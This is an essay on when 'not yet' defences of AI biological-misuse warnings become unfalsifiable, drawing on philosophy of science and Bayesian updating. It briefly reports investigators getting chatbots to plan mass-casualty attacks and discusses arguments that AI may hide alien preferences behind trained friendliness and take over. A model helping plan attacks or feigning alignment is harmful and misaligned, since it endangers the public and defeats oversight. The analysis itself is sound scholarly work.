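# How "Not Yet" Reasoning about AI Misuse Becomes Unfalsifiable

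## What a "not yet" explanation says

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. The most serious warnings are about mass-casualty attacks, especially with biological weapons, and they usually rest on the idea that AI could give many people a skill that only a few specialists now have. When no such attack comes, the people who gave the warning can answer that AI systems could not yet enable one, so the warning was early rather than wrong. This "not yet" explanation may well be true, but people can repeat it every year that no attack comes, and at some point listeners no longer learn anything about the world from it.

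Warnings about AI misuse go back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. The worry then was mostly fake news and spam. By 2023, AI developers were warning the US Senate about biological attacks. In early 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. As of early December 2026, there is still no publicly known biological or chemical mass-casualty attack that AI made possible.

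The wording has to be that narrow because terrorists do use AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) analysed twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram described using chatbots to plan attacks and build stronger explosives. However, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

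### Three explanations of a non-event

If someone warned of an AI-enabled biological attack and none came, the threat model may have been wrong. A threat model describes who would attack, by what means, and what currently stops them. The usual one assumes that attackers lack knowledge. But the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, and the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If the main barrier is logistics, or if few people want to carry out such an attack, then AI that supplies knowledge changes little. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge is the real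 barrier.

Another possibility is that safeguards worked, with models refusing requests and developers closing suspicious accounts. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that the AI developer Anthropic had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. These cases seem to support the safeguards explanation, though Anthropic declined to treat them as evidence of imminent threats "currently uplifted by Claude", its model. Safeguards are also unreliable. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan such attacks.

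The remaining possibility is that the capability had not arrived, which is the not-yet explanation proper. The key term here is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI over their chance without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, meaning the tools that the comparison group has, such as the internet without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. In physical laboratory work, tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing) remains a substantial barrier.

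Recent evidence from developers can be much weaker than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether a pre-launch version of the developer's model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. The developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift. But the trial had few participants, one large outlier and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect, so it only weakly supports the not-yet explanation.

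All three explanations fit a record with few or no incidents equally well. Telling them apart requires other evidence, especially from trials of models with their safeguards switched off and from the spread of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many of the model's safeguards.

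| If this is why nothing happened | Trials with safeguards off should find | Once capable open-weight models spread |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model was wrong | Any amount of uplift, even a lot | Attacks stay as rare as before |
| Safeguards worked | Substantial uplift | Serious attempts appear, first among users of those models |
| The capability had not arrived | Little uplift | Attempts appear only after trials begin to find uplift |

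More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might help a trained virologist but not a novice, while safeguards stop the virologist. Still, the table sets a rough limit on the not-yet explanation. Once good trials find substantial uplift for the people the warning was about, any continued absence of misuse needs a different explanation.

Someone can consistently hold one explanation for the past and another for the present. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), Peter Bergen argues that the fears after 11 September 2001 were hype, since terrorists only ever experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, but that AI and synthetic biology will now probably let them create pathogens. One of his reasons for taking the new alarm more seriously is that AI industry leaders are raising it rather than politicians. But who raises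 the alarm doesn't change how much the technology would help terrorists.

### The five claims inside a warning

A misuse warning sounds like one statement, but it usually bundles five, and they can be true or false separately:

1. **Capability:** what the model can do.
2. **Uplift:** how much that helps a person, measured against a baseline.
3. **Actor:** who would use the help.
4. **Event:** what harm follows.
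5. **Date:** by when.

The gap between capability and uplift is easy to overlook. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists tested in their own fields scored 22.1%. Chan and colleagues note that a result like this does not establish that the model can guide a person through an experiment from start to finish. The 2025 study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* makes the same distinction by separating knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which includes the tacit knowledge people typically gain only through years of practice.

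Uplift also varies with who receives it. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone actor gains information and troubleshooting help but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and turn the same information into a working capability. Insiders can get around the checks that would stop an outsider. States gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, though even a modest improvement may matter more in their hands. A claim that AI provides uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actor, the task and the baseline.

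Developers have to act before anyone can settle the actor and event claims, so they use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer or regulator, at which a model counts as dangerous and stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 is a set of such safeguards. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), trials that found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons contributed to the company's decision to apply that level to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not have to wait for an attack, identify an attacker or predict a date to make that decision.

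### Amodei's testimony of July 2023

The best-known warning with a date attached came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study, conducted with biosecurity experts, of whether AI could fill in the harder steps in causing biological harm. Some of the steps, he wrote, require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The study found that the systems of the day could fill in some of the harder steps, "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would by then supply "all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

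The extrapolation rested on growth in inputs. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model grows by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles each year. Multiplied together, those rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. Growth that fast makes better models likely, but calling the extrapolation "straightforward" obscures the fact that it doesn't show which missing step in a weapons process a better model will supply.

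Amodei made the capability claim most plainly of the five, and it is the one with a date. The window in the written text ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and has closed. The claim has held up rather well for knowledge that textbooks lack. In spring 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the troubleshooting test, as Transformer reported. The part about "all the missing pieces" is much more doubtful. A randomised trial with 153 novices found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly help them complete laboratory tasks, although Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis contending that researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. Since Amodei spoke of a "substantial risk", a clear failure of the capability to appear would make his estimate look too high but would not strictly make his sentence false.

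He implied an uplift claim, with Google and textbooks as the baseline, but gave no size for it, so nobody can judge it right or wrong without first choosing a number for him. His actor claim was that AI could greatly widen the range of people with "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack", but he did not say how many of those people would want to attack. He also forecast no event, so the absence of an attack by July 2026 does not refute anything in the written testimony.

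The guardrails condition complicates the scoring further, but it is still possible to check what AI can do without guardrails. Anthropic already had mitigations in place when Amodei testified, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. The condition was never met for those models, so a defender of the testimony could say that it was never tested. However, developers can test their own models with the refusals switched off. Open-source models provide a second check, since Amodei himself warned that bad actors could repurpose them once they became powerful enough.

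Amodei's spoken testimony was less careful than his written testimony. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a lightly edited record of the hearing. In his opening statement, Amodei left out the guardrails condition. Later he called the biological risks "likely to come in two to three years", which is stronger than "a substantial risk". In his closing recommendation, he told senators to target 2025, 2026 and "maybe even some chance of 2024". He also restored the condition, saying that without something to restrain what people can do with AI, "we're gonna have a really bad time". This was the closest he came to forecasting an event, but no one can check afterwards whether "a really bad time" happened.

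Others had already stated the warning more strongly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years "before we see" some of the most severe biological dangers. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* kept the word "could" but gave the time as "as little as two years" and did not mention guardrails in that sentence. A sceptic who remembers "bioweapons in two years" will be right to count a failed prediction, and a defender who goes back to the written text will be right that it contains no such prediction, because they are judging different versions of the warning.

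### Forecasts and precautions

Much of this confusion comes from treating two kinds of statement as one. A forecast says that something will happen by a certain time, perhaps with a probability attached. A precaution says that something might happen, and that the possible loss justifies checking or preparing now. In rough terms a precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the disaster if nobody acts, *r* is the share of that chance which the measure removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the measure. If *p* is 1%, a quiet period is what one should expect 99 times in 100 even with no measure in place. A non-event can refute a forecast of an event. It cannot refute a precaution, for the same reason that a year without a fire does not show that the smoke alarm was a mistake.

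Amodei mostly asked for precautions. He wanted a secure supply chain for AI chips and models, compulsory testing and auditing of new models, and money for research on measuring what models can do. Hendrix records that he told the hearing that being able to measure whether the risk is there was "really the critical thing".

Evidence can still count against a precaution, but it is a different kind of evidence. Critics can argue that *p* was always negligible, that the measure would not have stopped a real attacker, or that it prevented too much useful research. If good tests keep finding no uplift, *p* should fall, at least for the models tested. The weak point is the quality of the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. That is a sensible reason to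 be careful, but a poor test would also fail to rule this out, and the report describes thorough studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive and legally constrained. Being unable to rule out the risk is therefore a good reason for one round of caution and for a better test before the next.

A warning becomes hard to test when it sounds as urgent as a forecast but is defended as a precaution once its date has passed. Amodei's 2023 warning gave a date without specifying an event, whereas his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes, describes an event without dating it. He wrote that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The earlier window of two to three years also reappeared in a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, which Bettelheim and Owens reported.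 In that survey, 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many of the experts think AI already raises the risk.

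## Falsifiability, auxiliary assumptions and immunization

When a prediction fails, its author can give up the theory behind it or blame something else. People who give the not-yet explanation blame something else. Scientists have done the same for centuries and have sometimes been right, so doing it is not wrong in itself. Philosophers of science have tried for about a hundred years to say when it stops being reasonable.

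### Risky predictions

In Vienna in 1919, Karl Popper noticed that his friends admired the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain everything. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory explains both men just as easily. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory failed to fit, and he concluded that a good fit was no evidence for them.

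Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun would appear shifted slightly outward during an eclipse. Nobody expected this without the theory, and a clear absence of the shift would have refuted it. Popper made this kind of risk his criterion for science. He called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it.

Popper thought unfalsifiable ideas could still have value. In his view, nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, and a myth can later become testable. But observations can't support a claim while it remains unfalsifiable. So if a critic shows that a misuse warning is unfalsifiable, the danger may still be real, but neither quiet years nor alarming incidents are evidence for or against it.

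People sometimes keep defending a theory after its predictions fail. Popper's example was Marxism. Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, but his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper accepted that defenders can always rescue a theory this way, but he objected to it because a theory that can always be reinterpreted no longer rules anything out. To prevent this, he wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

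Popper's chapter *Falsifiability*, from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists four ways to escape a refutation. A theory's defender can add an ad hoc assumption, change a definition, question the experimenter's reliability or question the theorist's competence. Popper allowed a new auxiliary assumption (a side assumption needed to draw a testable prediction from the main claim) if it makes the theory more testable. He also allowed defenders to change a definition, provided they do so openly and examine the result afresh as a new theory. This rule about definitions applies to redefining uplift or moving a capability threshold after a disappointing result.

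In the same chapter, Popper argues that a few stray observations do not falsify a theory, because falsification requires an effect that others can reproduce. By that standard, one small trial should not be enough to refute or establish a misuse warning, whether or not it finds uplift.

### Why a rescue is always open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained why defenders always have somewhere to go. As *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes him, a physicist can never test an isolated hypothesis, "but only a whole group of hypotheses". When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one member of the group is wrong, but not which one. In symbols, where *H* is the main claim, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and *O* is the predicted observation:

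If *H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ, then *O*.
*O* does not occur.
Therefore at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false.

Suppose *H* is the claim that AI able to guide novices through weapons work will lead to a mass-casualty attack. *H* implies a publicly known attack by July 2026 only if we also assume that some model has the ability early enough, that its safeguards don't stop the user, that someone with murderous intent tries, that the police don't catch this person first, and that the public hears about the attack by then. If no such attack is publicly known by that date, *H* or at least one of the five assumptions is false. The not-yet explanation rejects the first assumption, and logic alone doesn't favour rejecting *H* instead.

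The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1953) went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, arguing that any statement can be "held true come what may" by someone willing to change enough other beliefs, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Philosophers often combine the two views as the Duhem-Quine thesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, objects that Duhem's view does not imply that one can always save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. The dispute hardly matters for misuse warnings, because there are many ways to save one by changing ordinary assumptions, without revising logic.

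Some ways of rescuing a theory from a failed prediction are better than others. Quine observed that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible and to keep them simple. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none there will give up that belief and leave physics alone. Choosing which assumption to blame therefore requires reasons beyond the failed prediction itself. Some reasons are about probability, since a shaky assumption deserves more of the blame than a secure one. Others concern what the rescue leads people to discover.

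### Neptune and Vulcan

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had misjudged how scientists behave. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he said that scientists "have thick skins" and do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. He described a large scientific theory as a research programme with a "hard core", such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that scientists adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and instead checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on it.

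Since everyone rescues theories, Lakatos judged rescues by their results. He called a research programme progressive if its revisions made new predictions that turned out to be true, and degenerating if they only explained facts already known. His example of degeneration was again Marxism, whose defenders explained workers' rising living standards, the revolution in industrially backward Russia and the uprisings in socialist countries only after they happened.

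Scientists can defend a theory against a failed prediction by adding an auxiliary assumption, which later observations may or may not support. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing it, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had told them to look. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers searched for Vulcan but never found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity that needed no extra planet.

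The same astronomer proposed both rescues to defend the same theory, and they had the same logical form, so nobody could have told from the form which would succeed. Both were respectable when he made them because they gave other astronomers something to look for. The failure of the Vulcan hypothesis shows only that a respectable rescue can be false. The hypothesis would have become ad hoc, meaning a change made only to save the theory, if its supporters had answered every failed search by claiming that the planet was harder to see than they had thought. *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) notes that astronomers gave up on Vulcan mainly because nobody had a good explanation of why it should be invisible.

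Lakatos's test has no deadline, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to AI warnings. He wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently, since a programme may need decades before it predicts anything successfully, and he did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating one in the hope of reviving it. On those terms, a person who has issued the same warning for ten years could ask for ten more. But he did demand that the record stay public, so that others can count how often a programme has predicted something and how often it has merely explained a failure.

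### The gardener and other escapes

In Flew, Hare and Mitchell (1971), *Theology & Falsification*, the philosopher Antony Flew described what happens when a defender keeps adjusting a claim after each failed test. Two explorers find a jungle clearing with both flowers and weeds, and one of them believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no one touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, scentless and silent. The other explorer finally asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

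Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a speaker who would accept nothing as counting against a claim denies nothing, and the claim has no content left. He called this "death by a thousand qualifications". The believer makes no obvious error at any single step. An invisible gardener would still have been a gardener, and the electric fence was a fair test of whether there was one. But each qualification removes a test, and none suggests a new one.

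Two replies in the same symposium limit how far the parable applies. R. M. Hare described a man who is convinced that all university teachers want to murder him and who takes every kindness as cunning. By Flew's test the man asserts nothing, yet the difference between his view and a sane person's plainly matters. In Basil Mitchell's more useful example, a resistance member in an occupied country meets a stranger who convinces him that they are secretly on the same side. The partisan keeps trusting the stranger even after seeing him in police uniform, handing over patriots. Mitchell argued that the partisan is still making a real assertion, because he admits that the evidence counts against it, even though he lets nothing count decisively. Mitchell thought that no one can say in advance how long such trust can last before it becomes silly.

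Mitchell's standard suits misuse warnings better than Flew's. It is probably too much to ask someone to name the single event that would make them drop a warning about AI and biological weapons, because the warning rests on many assumptions and no one event settles them all. It is fair to ask them which findings would make them less worried. Someone who can't name any is in the same position as Flew's believer, who lets nothing count against his belief.

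What the believer does is usually called immunization, a term from Hans Albert, a German philosopher in Popper's tradition. Lecture slides by Ondráček (2021) quote Popper crediting Albert with the "excellent term" immunized and adding that every theory becomes unfalsifiable if people allow every immunization. Popper concluded that "we must exclude at least some immunizations", which leaves open which ones to exclude.

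The Belgian philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman classified the common immunizing strategies. A chapter of *Here be Dragons* (Boudry 2011), drawn from their joint work, describes five types, with examples from astrology, psychoanalysis, alternative medicine and research on psychic powers. The last column of the table below applies each type to an imaginary misuse warning.

| Type of defence | Example from Boudry | How it would look in a misuse warning |
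|---|---|---|
| Moving targets | An astrologer words a prediction so that many different events could fulfil it | A warning of a biological attack turns into a warning of "serious misuse", which any crime involving a chatbot fulfils |
| Inferring the cause from the outcome | Freud inferred how much repressed energy causes an illness only after the patient fell ill | People infer that a model lacked the capability only from the fact that no attack came |
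| Conspiracy thinking | Aliens hide the evidence that they abduct people | Governments cover up the attacks |
| Changing the rules | Every patient is unique, so no clinical trial can test the treatment | No ethical trial can resemble a real plot, so no trial counts |
| Escape clauses | Sceptical observers suppress psychic powers | Some further skill, which nobody specifies, is still missing |

Boudry also considers a rescue more suspect when it lacks constraints, so that the same excuse could explain away any failure, or when it is used selectively. For example, an astrologer whose prediction from a birth date fails may say that the moment of conception mattered instead, but never mention conception when a prediction succeeds. The equivalent in AI would be to cite a model's high score on a virology test as proof that danger is near, and then to say after a year without incident that answering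 questions was never the real barrier. Both views are defensible, so the fault is in switching between them according to the result.

### Untestable claims and evasive defenders

Calling a claim "unfalsifiable" can mean that it has no testable content, or that it is testable but its defenders refuse to count any result against it. Popper thought psychoanalysis had the first problem and later Marxism the second. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, as Boudry reports, held instead that Freud's theory is falsifiable and that the real problem was the "tenacious unwillingness" of most of its defenders to accept evidence against it.

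Amodei has made both an open-ended prediction and a dated one. Waiting can hardly test his 2026 "sooner or later" remark, because however long nothing happens, it could still happen later. People can test his 2023 claim about what AI would be able to do in "two to three years" by examining the models of 2025 and 2026. If someone now reads "two to three years" as "fairly soon", the evasion comes from that reading, not from the original claim.

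An untestable claim needs more content, such as a date, a probability or a description of what the first signs would be. If a claim is already testable but its defenders are evasive, the remedy is to hold them to what they said.

Boudry warns that a theory is not always easy to separate from its defenders' excuses, because some theories have explanations for failed tests built in. Many researchers on psychic powers, for example, consider these powers elusive by nature, so a failed experiment fits the theory. Warnings about AI misuse can have a similar structure. If danger is said from the start to begin only above a certain level of ability, the warning implies a period without attacks below that level. This is legitimate if the author fixed the level in advance. But if the level is defined only as "whatever it takes for an attack to happen", no period without attacks could count against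 the warning.

### "The model was not capable enough"

The claim that "the model was not capable enough" is therefore an auxiliary assumption, like Le Verrier's planets. It could easily be false, and researchers can test it in trials with the safeguards off, without waiting for an attack and without knowing what terrorists intend or how well the police work.

The assumption has passed a test of this kind, the laboratory trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. The trial is some evidence for the not-yet explanation of the years up to then, at least where the warning concerned novices doing physical work, and it doesn't depend on the absence of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about trained people, and it doesn't apply to the stronger models of late 2026, which are different systems. Anyone who says that those models also fall short is making a new assumption that needs its own test.

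Without such evidence, the reasoning is circular because it infers that the models were too weak from the absence of an attack, then uses that weakness to explain the absence. Freud inferred causes from their outcomes in the same way. This reasoning would "explain" a decade without attacks despite superhuman models as easily as it explains the lack of attacks in 2023.

People who say "not yet" usually mean both that earlier models lacked some ability and that harm will follow once a model has it. A successful test can confirm the first claim without supporting the second. In that respect "not yet" is weaker than the Neptune hypothesis, because finding the planet also explained Uranus's orbit. To make the second claim testable, a defender has to specify the missing ability before a model acquires it and say what should change afterward, for instance that more people would attempt attacks and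 get further with them.

### The charge against AI doom arguments

The best-known recent accusation of unfalsifiability in AI comes from the founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will take over and kill everyone. This argument concerns the actions of AI systems themselves rather than people misusing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods produce systems with alien preferences, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will destroy humanity in pursuit of those preferences.

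Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the systems that come before a murderous superintelligence, and they call a theory with no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of the superintelligence itself. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since developers train the systems to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

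There is some tension in the essay, because if the friendliness of today's systems counts against the theory, as it argues, then the theory is falsifiable after all. The essay seems to acknowledge the ambiguity, since it says that Yudkowsky and Soares may be reinterpreting their past claims or may always have been too vague, and that the result is the same either way. But if the claims were always vague, the theory needs sharper predictions, whereas if they were clear and its defenders now read them differently, critics should quote the old predictions and score them. The accusation of evasiveness is more plausible, but it would need a list of dated predictions and later reinterpretations to support it, and the essay mostly describes the pattern in general terms.

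The strongest reply comes from a commenter on a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter argues that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour not to appear, or to be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. On this view, the theory implies an early period without serious trouble, so such a period can't refute it. The commenter adds that when researchers produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, which leaves no evidence those critics would accept.

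This reply is sound but incomplete. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry is not refuted by years of cars crossing it safely. But those crossings don't support the prediction either. The engineer has to support it in some other way, such as testing the steel or checking the calculation, and can't change the figure to 50 tonnes after a 40-tonne lorry has crossed safely. Logical argument can provide part of that support, as the commenter says, but only if its premises are true, and checking them can require evidence from existing systems. For example, whether training an AI resembles biological evolution closely enough to produce alien preferences depends partly on how existing systems turn out.

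Much of the disagreement is about whether danger arrives suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it is strong enough and any mistake is final. If the gap is sharp, we may learn little from observations made before it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which systems can resist control in some situations but not in others, as a large company can. If they are right, early versions of the failure should appear during that stage, and their absence would count against the theory.

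Misuse has such a middle stage almost by definition. A model can help with one step of a weapons project and not the next, or help a trained biologist before it helps a novice, and would-be attackers can try and fail. Researchers can measure most of this without a catastrophe, so people warning about misuse can point to partial results now and predict the next ones. Even someone who accepts the commenter's reply about AI takeover therefore has much less reason to accept it from them.

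## How much a non-event should lower belief in a warning

Testing a model is a better way to check a misuse warning than waiting for an attack. But most people judge warnings by whether the harm came, and a year without an attack is usually some evidence against a warning. We can use probability theory to calculate how much, which depends mainly on how confidently the harm was predicted.

### What confidence costs

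Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Suppose that a warning is either right or wrong. If it is right, every new generation of AI models has a hazard *h*, meaning the chance that an attack happens in that generation, given that none has happened so far. If it is wrong, no attack comes. Someone who at first gives the warning a probability *p* of being right should, after *k* generations without an attack, give it a probability of

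*p*(1 − *h*)ᵏ / (*p*(1 − *h*)ᵏ + 1 − *p*)

The part before the slash is the chance that the warning is right and no attack has happened anyway. The part after the slash adds the chance that the warning is wrong, which makes it the total chance of seeing no attack. For someone who starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Hazard per generation if the warning is right | Belief after 3 quiet generations | Belief after 10 quiet generations |
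|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | practically zero |

A confident warning loses most of its credibility within a few quiet generations, while a cautious one loses almost none. Belief falls below 5% after five quiet generations if the warning put the hazard at 50% per generation, but only after 146 if it put the hazard at 2%. The confident person also gains more credibility if an attack does come, so this does not simply reward timidity. If an attack comes in the next generation, someone who gave it a 50% chance will have assigned it 25 times the probability that someone who said 2% did, and listeners should shift their trust toward the first person accordingly.

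The same arithmetic explains why people disagree about Amodei's 2023 Senate hearing. Suppose two people each thought there was a 50% chance that the witnesses were right. One took the warning to mean a 70% chance of an attack within three years, while the other took "a substantial risk" to mean 20%. With no attack by now, the first person's belief in the witnesses should have fallen to 23%, and the second's only to 44%. The 70% and 20% are illustrative, since Amodei gave no probability.

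The hazard in the formula must be the chance of an attack after allowing for everything that might prevent it. Suppose a threat model implies a 50% chance of an attack per generation if nobody intervenes, but safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. The hazard is then 5%, and three generations without an attack lower belief in the warning from 50% only to 46%. A defender of the warning can fairly point this out, but needs evidence other than the absence of attacks that the safeguards are that good.

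The not-yet explanation works in the same way. Suppose two people each give a warning a 50% chance of being right, and agree that, if it is right, an attack will follow as soon as a model can guide a novice. One thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation will be able to do this, and the other thinks there is a 90% chance. If the next generation brings no attack, the first person's belief in the warning should fall to 47% and the second person's to 9%. Both can say afterwards that the model was not capable enough, but only the first expected this. Gershman (2019) applies this kind of Bayesian reasoning to human thinking in general, and argues that people who protect a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption can be updating rationally if their prior beliefs had the right structure.

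### The doctor and the drug

The best-known defence of repeated warnings is Scott Alexander's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). In it, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and his doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns him not to go above 100 mg, but he takes 250 mg and then, after another warning, 500 mg, and is fine both times. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong every time, so he takes 1,000 mg, which kills him.

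Alexander's lesson is that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. He applies it to the war in Ukraine, where some commentators argued that the worriers had been proved wrong because Vladimir Putin did not start a world war over several earlier deliveries of Western weapons. If the worriers meant that each new weapon carried a 2% risk of a nuclear strike, then three deliveries without one should lower the probability a person gives their claim only from 50% to 48.5% (the first result in the table above). That drop is small but not zero, so Alexander's wording is slightly too generous.

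He thinks only some repeated warnings deserve this protection. His counterexample is a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. They win, it doesn't happen, and she says it again. Alexander argues that a drug is more likely to be toxic as the dose rises, whereas nothing makes a dictatorship more likely at each election than at the last. With Penny, he would start from a small, fixed chance per term and change it only for new evidence, such as her claim to special knowledge. He imagines someone who thinks the chance is 0.00001%, hears Penny say 90%, trusts her estimate as much as their own and settles on 45%. After three uneventful terms, that person should be down to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, the person should lose trust in her much more slowly.

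The distinction is a good one, but rising risk protects a warning only for a while. Suppose we start with 50% belief in a warning that implies a 1% chance of an attack in the first generation of models, doubling with each new one. After five generations without an attack, belief in the warning has fallen only to 42%, and the chance of an attack in the next generation has risen from 0.5% to 13%. So far this is what Alexander describes. But two more generations without an attack bring belief down to 15%, because by then the warning implied that an attack was quite likely. A reader of the essay made the same point about lifespans. Fidel Castro reaching 90 would be no reason to doubt that he was mortal, but reaching 150 would have been a reason to consider other explanations.

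Alexander sensibly recommends starting from a "rapidly rising graph" of how powerful AI becomes over time. But the graph needs numbers before the quiet period begins, and he gives none for AI. Without them, a defender of the warning can always say that the steep part of the curve is still ahead.

### Whether AI must become dangerous eventually

The argument also depends on the premise that AI will eventually be able to cause serious harm. Everyone agrees that any drug is toxic at some dose, so the doctor and the patient can only disagree about which dose. Alexander thinks AI is similar. He would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists commit attacks, "so we're arguing about when we reach that threshold".

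If this premise is certain, no quiet period can lower belief in it. In the formula, setting *p* to 100% gives 100% however many generations pass. That certainty is reasonable for human mortality, where the evidence is overwhelming. For AI, several readers complained that it assumes what the two sides disagree about. One asked when someone who wrongly believes that something is inevitable should discover the mistake. Nobody gave a fully satisfying answer for AI, because there is no equivalent of the actuarial tables that show how remarkable a 150-year-old would be. The closest answer was to assign some probability in advance to the event never happening, and to raise that probability as time passes without it.

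How plausible the premise is depends on which danger it refers to. If it only means that AI can help terrorists in some way, it is already true. But that doesn't imply that an AI-enabled attack with mass casualties will ever happen. People who agree that AI will be able to help terrorists can disagree about the capability only in when they expect it to arrive, but they can still disagree about whether such an attack will happen at all.

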